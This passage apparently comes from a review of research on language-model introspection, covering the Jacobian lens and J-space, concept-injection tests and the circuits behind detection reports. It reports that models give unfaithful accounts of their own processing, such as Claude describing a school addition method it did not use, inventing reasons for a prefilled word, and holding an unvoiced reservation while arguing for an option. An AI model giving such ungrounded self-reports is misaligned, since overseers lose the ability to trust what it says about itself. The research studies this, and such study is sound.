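In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found a similar gap in finished models. Eight models could not say whether someone had altered their processing, although probes on two of them detected the alterations 95.8% and 75.0% of the time. One model with extra training on such reports got all 200 test trials right, so the transformer's design had not made the reports impossible. The next section covers which contents models can in fact put into words.

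The last route is the model's own text. Once a model has written *rive*, every layer can use that word when processing later tokens. But a token chosen from a vocabulary of about 37,000, like the one Vaswani and colleagues used for translation into German, conveys at most about 15 bits, whereas a residual-stream vector contains thousands of numbers. Anyone can also read the text, so it gives the model no privileged access.

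### The limits set by layer order

Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forwards through the text, but never back down. A head in layer 30 can use what the first 29 layers computed at earlier tokens, but not what layer 30 or any higher layer computed there. Heads in the same layer cannot use one another's results because they run in parallel.

In a 64-layer model, the result of attention in layer 20 is available to 44 further layers, which may be enough to interpret it and prepare a report, while the result from layer 60 is available to only four. Attention in layer 64 can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model writes. Producing more text does not remove this limit, because each new token goes through the same layers in the same order, and only information that the model has put into words can enter again at the first layer.

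Kulveit's results are consistent with this. The injection was in layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer network, and signs of a "yes" appeared only around layer 48. They were strongest around layers 58 to 62, then weakened sharply just before the output. An injection near the top would have left few layers in which these signs could develop.

A model can have enough layers and still answer wrongly. Rubin and colleagues' fully pretrained model, which also has 64 layers, answered correctly 89.6% of the time when the alteration came at the first layer but only 37.7% when it came six layers later. A shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the drop, because 57 layers remained after the later alteration.

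### What would count as an attention schema

An attention schema in a transformer would be a variable in the activations that predicts the attention pattern, helps control it and informs the model's report about it. Because the layers run in order, the network would have to compute this variable before the attention it controls, either in a lower layer or at an earlier token, so the variable would be partly a forecast. It would also have to leave a trace that the layers producing the report could use.

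The first two requirements are easy to meet in a trivial way. A head's query helps determine its attention weights, so it both predicts and controls them, but it needn't represent attention at all. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "big", and features representing "opposite" contributed to the queries of the relevant heads. Suppressing those features made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead. The features helped control attention, but they represented the task. A schema would have to represent where attention is going, in a simplified form that covers many heads and applies to many kinds of text.

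*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to split the match between queries and keys into components that people can interpret. This could help researchers find a candidate for what a report could use, such as a component that appears in the queries of many heads and tracks which word those heads together attend to most.

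Researchers could then apply the test that Normandale and colleagues propose. If the candidate indicates "bank" while the model is translating, changing it to indicate "river" should shift both the heads and the model's later report towards "river". If they instead forced the heads towards "river" and left the candidate unchanged, the model should still report "bank". This mistaken report would be the most informative result, because a report that drew directly on what the heads had fetched would be "river".

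By contrast, redirecting the router heads' attention changes the answer. But the models in that experiment were asked which token had been altered, not where their attention was, and the heads were only retrieving that answer.

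## Which internal contents a language model can put into words

Probes can detect alterations inside a network that the model fails to report, so some of a network's contents must be easier to put into words than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a way to find the contents that a model is ready to put into words. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to global workspace theory, in which awareness depends on a signal reaching systems throughout the brain.

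### The Jacobian lens

Suppose an experimenter slightly changes the residual stream at one token in a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention heads carry some of it to later tokens, so the final vectors there change slightly too. A table called a Jacobian records how much each number in a final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier vector. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues computed

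*J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,*

where *h* is the vector at a token in that layer and *h_final* is the final vector at the same token or a later one. They averaged over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. To read a vector *h*, they then calculated

*lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h)).*

*J h* estimates what *h* tends to contribute to final vectors, *norm* rescales the result, and *W* is the table the network uses to turn a final vector into a score for every token. The output is a ranked list of tokens, many of them whole words.

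A vector may make a word more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts leaves the vector's general tendency to make the model say the word, now or later. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly to *h*. It finds many of the same words in later layers but mostly produces noise in earlier ones.

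### The size and location of the J-space

Every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that the lens maps to that token. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so a mixture of enough of them could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations you can make by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Most activations are not in the J-space, but each has a J-space component, the closest such mixture.

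The J-space operates from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. Before that range the J-lens shows mostly noise, perhaps because it works badly there, and after it the lens mostly shows the next token. Within the range, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but they never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

Those 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 on the list were in the J-space after the model had read only the first few. The model apparently represented the category through the words that belong to it.

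### Changing the answer by swapping a concept

To test whether reports depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another using

*h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).*

Here *V* holds the J-lens vectors of the two concepts, *c* is the amount of each in the activation, and *σ* exchanges the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same. In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After "Soccer" was swapped with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

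Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the J-space does more than record a decision made elsewhere. That is right, but the lens selects vectors for their effect on what the model says, so adding the "Rugby" vector unsurprisingly produces "Rugby". It would be more informative to test whether other parts of the network's representation of rugby would work as well.

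Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each concept by recording the model's activations when they asked about that concept and subtracting the average activations for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then scaled the two parts to the same size and used each to swap concepts.

| What they swapped | New concept among the model's top five answers |
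|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The remainder's effect fell to zero when they also prevented it from altering the J-space. So most of what the network represents about a concept has little direct influence on whether the model names it.

The J-space also affects reasoning that the model does not put into words. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" during the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time. The lens selected the "spider" representation for its tendency to make the model say "spider", which does not explain why later layers would use it to look up a number of legs.

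Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered a simpler explanation in a commentary that Anthropic invited: "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, so that swapping the country also partly swaps its capital. If so, swapping the intermediate concept (the country) and swapping the answer (the capital) should work equally well in the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier. Nanda replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, where the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The simpler explanation may therefore be right for some questions, but Nanda found it hard to apply to more abstract cases, such as a model that plans a rhyme and chooses earlier words to fit it.

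### Saying French and writing Spanish

A network may use a piece of information while its reports depend on something else. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages, none of which named the language it was written in, and swapped that language for another in the J-space. The table shows their example of swapping "Spanish" for "French" with a Spanish passage.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
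|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for all these kinds of task, so finding a word there does not show that the network is using it for the task at hand. The swap affected only the question's tokens, so the network could still draw on the unchanged passage when continuing in Spanish.

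Another experiment does not have this limitation. When a text has lines of roughly equal length, a model has to count characters to know where to break the next line. While the model continued such a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties at every token did not move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered F, and the swap changed this to S.

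The model evidently has information about line length in a form it can use but not report, and produces a reportable version when a task requires one. The researchers found a similar pattern with grammar when they asked the model a question before showing it a passage. Asked which word came next, the model correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question was which part of speech came next.

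This matters for self-reports because people usually ask for them too late for the question to change how the network processed the text. If a model translates a sentence and someone then asks what it focused on, the answer may be a new judgment about the text, even if the network used related information while translating.

### Holding something in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", along with "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without these instructions, the concepts almost never appeared.

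The model has less control over these contents than this suggests. Mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. When the model was told not to think about a concept, the concept appeared there about as often as when the prompt just mentioned it. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task was more effective at keeping it out.

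An instruction can also change the J-space without changing the rest of the processing. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose in the lens. They had also built a probe to detect Python code without using the J-space. Its reading hardly changed with the instruction, although it changed a lot when the code really was Python. If the model then reported that it was thinking of the code as Python, the report could be grounded in the J-space but misleading about how the network was processing the code.

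### What post-training adds

The J-space already exists in the base model, which has only been pretrained, but post-training changes its contents. In one test, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. While reading the message, the base model had "pain" and "feels" in its J-space, while the post-trained model had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The post-trained model's J-space already contained the assessment that an assistant would need for its reply.

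Some of the new contents seem to concern the model's own behavior. When the post-trained model played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the J-space at the start of its turn. When the researchers started its answer with an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared right after, much more strongly than in the base model. The model did not voice the objection, and in 88% of cases it argued for the option. The J-space can therefore hold an apparent reservation that never appears in the model's answer.

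The most suggestive result came from telling the models not to think about a concept while they copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway, in both the base and post-trained models. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared, on 93% of trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model, as did "damn", on 82% and 30%. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept.

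Anthropic's summary suggests that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because the instruction itself might have prompted "damn" and "fail". Since suppression failed on nearly every trial, they could not check whether these words disappeared when it succeeded. An experimenter could test this by removing the forbidden concept from the J-space while leaving the instruction in place. If the words remained, they would not depend on the failure.

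The researchers also had the model describe its stream of consciousness while they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, in the earlier part of the J-space's range. The descriptions stayed fluent but became more mechanical. The same happened to the model's descriptions of another person's experience, and its short stories used less experiential language. The J-space seems to support experiential writing about anyone, so the change does not show that the model's descriptions of itself had reported its own states.

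### Reporting a result and reporting a method

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the network had not used it.

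Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns in training to add by whatever method produces correct sums, but learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare this to experiments in which people confidently explain choices they never made. They suspect that the J-space has a similar gap between what a system does and what it reports doing, but say there is not yet enough evidence.

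A later calculation shows more precisely where such a gap could arise. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Gurnee and colleagues changed these and other contents in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 70 becomes much more likely, as 63 + 7 requires |
| 21 → 63 | 133 becomes much more likely, as 63 × 2 + 7 requires |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | changes to 70, as 21 × 3 + 7 requires |
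| 4 or 17 → another number | essentially none |

The intermediate result 21 is in the J-space, so the model may be able to report it. However, the addition that produced it seems to take place elsewhere, since changing 4 or 17 in the J-space has no effect. A model could therefore correctly report that it had reached 21 without having access to how it did so. But for the multiplication, the J-space contains "doubled", which names the operation as well as its result.

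To report a result, a model needs the result in a form it can put into words. To give a grounded report of its method, it also needs a representation of the method, and getting a sum right doesn't guarantee that it has one. Ericsson and Simon similarly thought that people could report the intermediate results of a sum more reliably than the reasons for their behavior.

An experimenter could use the multiplication to test reports about method by swapping "doubled" for "tripled" in the J-space, then asking the model what it did to 21 before it writes an answer it could work backwards from. The model would mention tripling if its report was based on the J-space, and doubling if it was based on the visible problem.

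The lens could miss a representation of the method even if the network had one, because it can only show concepts that correspond to single tokens. For example, it shows "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot". A method that combines a rough total with an exact last digit has no single-word name. Gurnee and colleagues have developed versions of the lens for longer words and phrases, but these need more computation and have other problems.

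### One workspace or many reportable contents

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the modern form of global workspace theory, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. They initially objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden commitment to one interpretation that they consider a sign of conscious access in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for it by blending the input embeddings of two countries in various proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions, but from about layer 38 onwards the network represented mostly one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also see preliminary signs of self-monitoring, and want to know whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

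In another commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims of increasing strength. They find strong evidence for the first, that some representations are available for both reasoning and report. They are less sure of the second, that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The third is that the stream is a workspace of the kind the theory describes, which broadcasts to separate specialised modules, but nobody has shown that language models have such modules. Butlin and colleagues also note that J-lens vectors might have broad effects simply because the lens selects influential vectors.

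If a language model uses the same mechanism to put all its reportable contents into words, evidence that one kind of report is grounded gives some reason to trust other kinds. Researchers will have to test each kind of report separately if the mechanisms differ.

Some evidence supports a shared route. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the J-space's layers that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. With these heads switched off, the model named a concept planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence about these heads inconclusive, because the averages used to identify them could hide heads that each carry only part of the J-space.

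### Whether a reportable content is a higher-order representation

When the lens shows "Spanish", the network is representing the language of a passage. This representation is first-order even when it is available for report, because the model can answer "Spanish" without representing anything about its own state.

Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. They compare the line-length experiment to blindsight, because in both cases information guides behavior but can't be reported. A higher-order theorist would attribute blindsight to a missing higher-order representation. But the count could also become reportable if the network copied it into a more accessible format, without representing anything about itself. The J-space does seem to copy contents in this way, whereas the pointer in Lau's theory indicates where a representation is and how to treat it. But Gurnee and colleagues suggest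 that words like "fake" or "imagine" might work as tags that change how the network treats other contents.

The words "thinking" and "focused" in the citrus experiment are better candidates for a self-model, because they describe a mental act. They also appeared in earlier layers than "orange", as if the network represented what it was doing before it represented the result. Gurnee and colleagues think attention schema theory would predict something like this. But the prompt had told the model to concentrate, so "focused" may represent the instruction. If the word is part of a self-model, it should follow the network's actual state, and so should fade if an experimenter removed the citrus fruits from the J-space and left the instruction alone.

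Nanda found another candidate in Qwen. When the model processed ambiguous sentences, the lens showed tokens such as the Chinese characters for "what does this mean", and preliminary evidence suggests that they affect the processing. The tokens could represent that the sentence is unclear or that the network has not settled on a meaning. If the ambiguous word were "bank", researchers could push the network towards the riverside sense without changing the sentence and see whether the tokens disappear. Their disappearance might not settle the question, because the network could have begun to represent the sentence as clear.

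## Planting a concept in the network and asking the model about it

In 2025, Lindsey introduced concept injection as a test of self-reports, with experiments on nine Claude models. Most later studies have adapted his procedure.

### The procedure

To test whether a model can detect an injected "bread", an experimenter following Lindsey would do this:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the residual stream in one layer, at the last token before the answer.
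2. Do the same for 100 other words, such as "desks" and "laughter", and subtract their average: *v = h(bread) − average h(other words)*.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. On injection trials, add *αv* to the residual stream in the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
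5. Have another model grade the answer. A success has to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name bread or something close to it. It also must not mention bread before claiming the detection.

The subtraction removes what the model represents when asked about any topic, and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. Lindsey accepts that the vector may also carry other meanings.

The rule about order exists because the vector stays in place while the model writes, so a model that has already written "bread" could see from its own text that the word doesn't belong. But the grading instructions also accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept. That is close to Lindsey's example in which a stimulus pushes a model into saying "love", so some responses graded as successes may be weaker evidence than a plain yes.

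Strengths are not comparable across studies. Lindsey multiplied the concept vector by 1, 2, 4 or 8. Rubin and colleagues first measured the length of a typical vector in the residual stream, so their strength of 4 means adding a vector four times that length.

### What the Claude models answered

Lindsey tried 50 concepts in layers throughout each network. Opus 4.1 reached its 20% success rate at a strength of 2 (4 was about as good), in a layer roughly two thirds of the way through. These answers show how it succeeded and failed:

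| Injected concept | Answer from Opus 4.1 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Constellations | said at once that it detected an injected thought, and named constellations | success |
| Ocean | denied detecting anything, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed" | failure |
| Amphitheaters, in a later layer | denied it, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", then corrected itself | failure, because the word came first |
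| Vegetables, at high strength | "fruits and vegetables are good for me" | failure |

At low strengths the model usually reported nothing, and at very high strengths it produced garbled text. The useful range varied by concept. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Even a successful answer is only partly grounded. Opus 4.1 added that it was aware of Orion and the Big Dipper in particular, and that the thought felt artificially placed. Lindsey can verify that a concept was injected and that it concerned constellations, but he thinks the model may have made up the rest.

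The model sometimes detected an injected vector without meaningfully identifying it. Lindsey injected random vectors scaled to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, and Opus 4.1 reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials. At strength 4, concept vectors with their signs reversed triggered detection about as well as ordinary ones. In both cases the model named words with no discernible pattern, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects the model made these words up, although the detection itself may have been real.

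Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. If the vectors made the model more inclined to say yes to anything, it should have wrongly answered yes to questions like "Do penguins live at the North Pole?", but Opus 4.1 did not. The vectors might also have made the model more likely to talk about the planted concept, such as bread, and claiming a detection gave it a way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was 18% of 50 trials, similar to before. The next section covers these and other explanations in more detail.

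The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the proportion of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 responses suggested any awareness of the concept.

Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study and clearly did best. Among the others, more capable models were not reliably better at detecting injections. Lindsey also tested unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some of these often claimed an injection on control trials, which none of the released models did.

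### Thoughts, text and accidental words

A vector that Lindsey derived from text about bread might cause the model to misread its input, as if the word "bread" were on the page. To check this, he injected a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence, and asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All nine models could do both on the same material far more often than chance, so the injection had evidently not overwritten the sentence. Naming the concept is less impressive here, because the vector makes that word more likely anyway.

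Lindsey's experiment on unintended words is harder to explain away. He asked models for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence about, say, a crooked painting, and wrote the answer "bread" for them, a technique known as prefilling. When he then asked whether they had meant to say it, Claude models usually called it an accident. But Opus 4.1 did so less often if he had injected "bread" while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. In one case it made up a story to explain why bread had come to mind, much as people gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had rejected.

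In two controls, injecting a different word or injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer did not have the same effect. The model's later judgment therefore depended on its earlier activations and not only on the visible text. Lindsey suggests that attention heads compare the word in the transcript with a record of the word the model had earlier predicted. That record is about the closest thing to an intention in the experiment, but the comparison could work without the network representing the record as one of its own states.

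This effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injections at the layer best for detecting thoughts had no such effect, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

Finally, Lindsey tested whether models could change their own activations on request. He told them to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about aquariums, and compared their activations with the "aquariums" vector. The match was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums, but it usually stayed above the baseline for unrelated words even when he told them not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. Sentences that merely affirmed or denied that aquariums exist made much less difference. In Opus 4.1 the match faded to the baseline by the last layer, but in the oldest models it persisted, so they were closer to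 saying the word. This experiment tests control, and a model could pass it without being able to report anything.

### Injections the model denies

Most of the later work uses open models, whose activations anyone can inspect. Kulveit, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and Douglas showed that an answer of "no" can hide a good deal of information. They injected a vector into Qwen and removed it before asking the model about it. With the plainest prompt, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. But when they applied the logit lens a few layers before the output, the two cases differed greatly.

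Adding the accurate explanation to the prompt raised these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%, increasing *d′* from about 0.1 to 2.2. The *d′* estimate is rough because the figures are averages over concepts. The explanation apparently helped information already in the network reach the answer.

The explanation was one of six background texts, including none at all, which the team combined with four ways of describing the intervention. They scored each of the 24 prompts by averaging the proportion of correct answers with and without an injection, so that guessing would give 50%. Several results are odd:

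- Telling the model, falsely, that someone had fine-tuned its weights worked even better than the truth. With the explanatory text, accuracy was 84% for the false description and 70% for the true one. The model could apparently tell that something had happened without being able to tell what.
- Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68% with no background text and 84% with meaningless filler.
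- In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory text reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which means that the model said yes more readily without an injection than with one.

The team acknowledges a weakness in the vague question. An injected concept may well be salient, so a model could answer yes because of the concept alone, without representing that anyone had put it there.

The researchers also tested whether the network retained information about which concept had been injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, asked which one it was, and used the logit lens to read the model's preferred number in layer 62 of 64. With the best prompt, the reading was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, it carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). This shows that information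 about the concept remained after the vector was removed and could influence the choice of a number, but not that the network recognised the concept as injected. The information also weakened by the last layer, so the layer 62 reading overstates how well the model's answers would have identified the concept.

### Which sentence and how strongly

Asking models where a concept was injected, rather than whether one was, avoids the problem of a general inclination to say yes. In *Introspection via localization*, Godet (2025) showed models five sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and prefilled an answer about the injected thought's location, leaving the model to supply only the sentence number. Because Godet injected the same concept into each of the five sentences in turn, a model that simply favors "3" will be right only a fifth of the time.

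Models with as few as about a billion parameters did better than chance, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, got 49 of 50 predictions right when the injection was in layer 18 of 62.

Godet argued that only introspection could produce such high accuracy. A reader then ran the test on a Qwen model but asked which sentence was abstract, and the model picked the injected sentence at least as often. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, it picked the injected one no more often than chance. So the injection doesn't make the model choose that sentence for every question, but the model can pick it out without being asked about an injected thought. The network might detect only that one sentence is unusual.

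*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of test with the yes-or-no question in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Injections pushed the model toward "yes" even on unrelated questions. An injection that raised the score of "yes" over "no" by 3.19 on the detection question raised it by 3.22 on questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, and the two shifts were almost identical at every layer and strength. The model's apparent accuracy at detection, which reached 97% after correcting for its usual preference for "no", may therefore reflect a general shift toward "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also describes yes-or-no detection as unreliable in small models for this reason.

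Questions about location and strength gave better results. Llama identified which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy. In the strength test, Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and asked which injection was stronger. They also swapped the strengths so that a preference for the first sentence would cancel out. Accuracy reached 83% for strengths of 7 and 3 and was lower for 5 and 3, so the model's answers depended to some extent on the size of the disturbance. The researchers did not ask the model to name the concept, to avoid causal bypassing.

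The model lost both abilities when the injection came after about the tenth of its 32 layers. To find out why, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept in layer 2 and followed it through the network. In layer 3, all 32 attention heads increased their attention most to the correct sentence out of five. But the logit lens gave the right answer only 28% of the time at layer 4, rising to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, while the disturbance faded. They conclude that a late injection leaves the network too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. The measurements fit this account, but the researchers did not alter the heads to see whether the answers changed. Rubin and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that a shortage of layers is not the full explanation, because accuracy in their model fell sharply while 57 layers still remained.

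### How an injection becomes a yes

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal processes Gemma 3 27B uses to answer Lindsey's original question. They injected 500 concepts, mostly in layer 37. The model said it detected a thought on about 39% of the trials with an injected concept and on none of the control trials.

Each layer of a transformer contains, besides its attention heads, a block called an MLP that processes the vector at each token separately. Macar and colleagues analysed these blocks with transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that split an MLP's work into many small components, or features. They propose that detection happens in three stages:

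1. The injected vector activates features they call evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each responds to a push in a particular direction. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and similar turns in a text.
2. The evidence carriers suppress a second set of features, called gates, in layers 45 to 61. The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they promote the answer "No".
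3. With the gates suppressed, the default "No" loses its support, and the model can say yes.

The model thus says yes mainly because something has stopped it from saying no. Macar and colleagues tested the account by changing parts of the network:

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| During an injection, reset the layer-45 MLP to its usual output | detection falls from 39.0% to 24.2% |
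| During an injection, reset the 200 strongest gates to their usual activity | detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Without an injection, suppress the gates as an injection would | detection rises to as much as 25.1% |
| Remove the 200 features that most promote "Yes" | no meaningful change |
| During an injection, remove the evidence carriers for the main gate | the gate's activity roughly doubles |
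| During an injection, remove only the top-ranked evidence carriers | detection falls slightly |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that the gates affect the answer in both directions, although suppressing them accounts for only part of the effect of a real injection. The fifth row shows that evidence carriers suppress the main gate, and the researchers found the same for two other gates. The path from any particular evidence carrier to the answer is less certain, because there are hundreds of thousands of these features and no small group of them seems to be essential. All of these results depend on how faithfully the transcoders copy the original MLPs.

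A simpler theory, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes", can't be the whole mechanism. If it were, injecting a vector and injecting its opposite would never both lead to detection. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the opposite direction. For 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. One direction did explain a substantial part of the variation between concepts.

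### Detecting a thought without naming it

The gates matter much less for naming the concept. When Macar and colleagues prefilled the answer with a statement that the model had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2%. Naming worked best with injection in a late layer, while detection worked best with injection in the middle layers. This makes sense if naming requires little more than the injected vector influencing the next word.

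A model can be good at detecting an injection but bad at naming the concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that process images as well as text and counted three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of concept injections and only 9% of random ones, but it named the concept 3.3% of the time. It produced the word more often, 8.7% of the time, under a prompt that measured how far the injection alone would steer it. Among the models that followed that prompt, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when the researchers asked about its thoughts than it did under that prompt.

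Given these results, "I detect an injected thought about bread" should be treated as two reports, one that a thought was injected and one that it is about bread. The first can be grounded when the second is a guess, and a high success rate at naming the concept would be little evidence about the first.

### Where the "no" comes from

The gate is active by default, and an injection in either direction suppresses it. Macar and colleagues found this pattern much more clearly in the finished Gemma model than in the base model. The base model also couldn't do the task, claiming an injection on 42% of control trials and about the same proportion of injection trials.

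To find out which part of post-training makes the difference, the researchers tested OLMo, an open model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. Training the model to imitate good answers did not help, as its false-alarm rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than its hit rate after that stage. The improvement came with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. After DPO, the hit rate was 9.8 points higher than the false-alarm rate.

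The researchers repeated this training under different conditions, starting from the version that had only learned by imitation:

| Additional training | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with better and worse answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with better and worse answers reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 |

The benefit seems to come from the comparison between answers, since training on any single subject helped at least a little and leaving out any one subject did not remove the benefit. This does not explain why learning which answers people prefer should help a model detect a disturbance in its activations, and Macar and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism.

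Post-training also teaches models to refuse requests, and perhaps to deny that they have thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's residual stream that drives refusals raised detection of planted concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both detected a concept and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

This large increase could come mostly from a lower threshold for reporting injections rather than a better ability to detect them. After the change, *d′* was about 1.8. The original model would have had the same *d′* if its true false-alarm rate had been about 0.1%, a rate that would take many hundreds of control trials to distinguish from zero. In that case, the original model was just as sensitive to injections but had a much higher threshold for reporting them. Macar and colleagues similarly say that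 ordinary prompts fail to bring out this ability. They also raised detection by training a small addition to the network, which a later section discusses along with other attempts to train such reports.

However, the gates kept their pattern after the researchers removed the refusal direction, so the gates and refusal are not the same thing. Trained denial therefore seems to have at least two parts: a default "No" that an injection can switch off, and a separate reluctance that makes the "No" harder to overcome. Kulveit and his co-authors think such gates could explain why the "yes" in their Qwen model faded in the last few layers, but they haven't tested this.

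### Heads that carry the evidence

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a circuit of attention heads for the task described earlier, in which a model has to say which of ten tokens someone altered or answer "none". The circuit's "gate heads" pass on information that leads the model to report a change, unlike Macar and colleagues' similarly named gates, which suppress a "yes" answer.

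The researchers selected 32 gate heads in each of three models and swapped the heads' outputs between runs with and without an injection. The first column of results shows how often the model answered "none" when there was an injection, before and after the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run without one. The second shows how often the model named a position when there was no injection, before and after they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run with one.

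| Model | "None" despite an injection | A position named without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38% → 82% | 11% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% → 61% | 37% → 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% → 81% | 12% → 63% |

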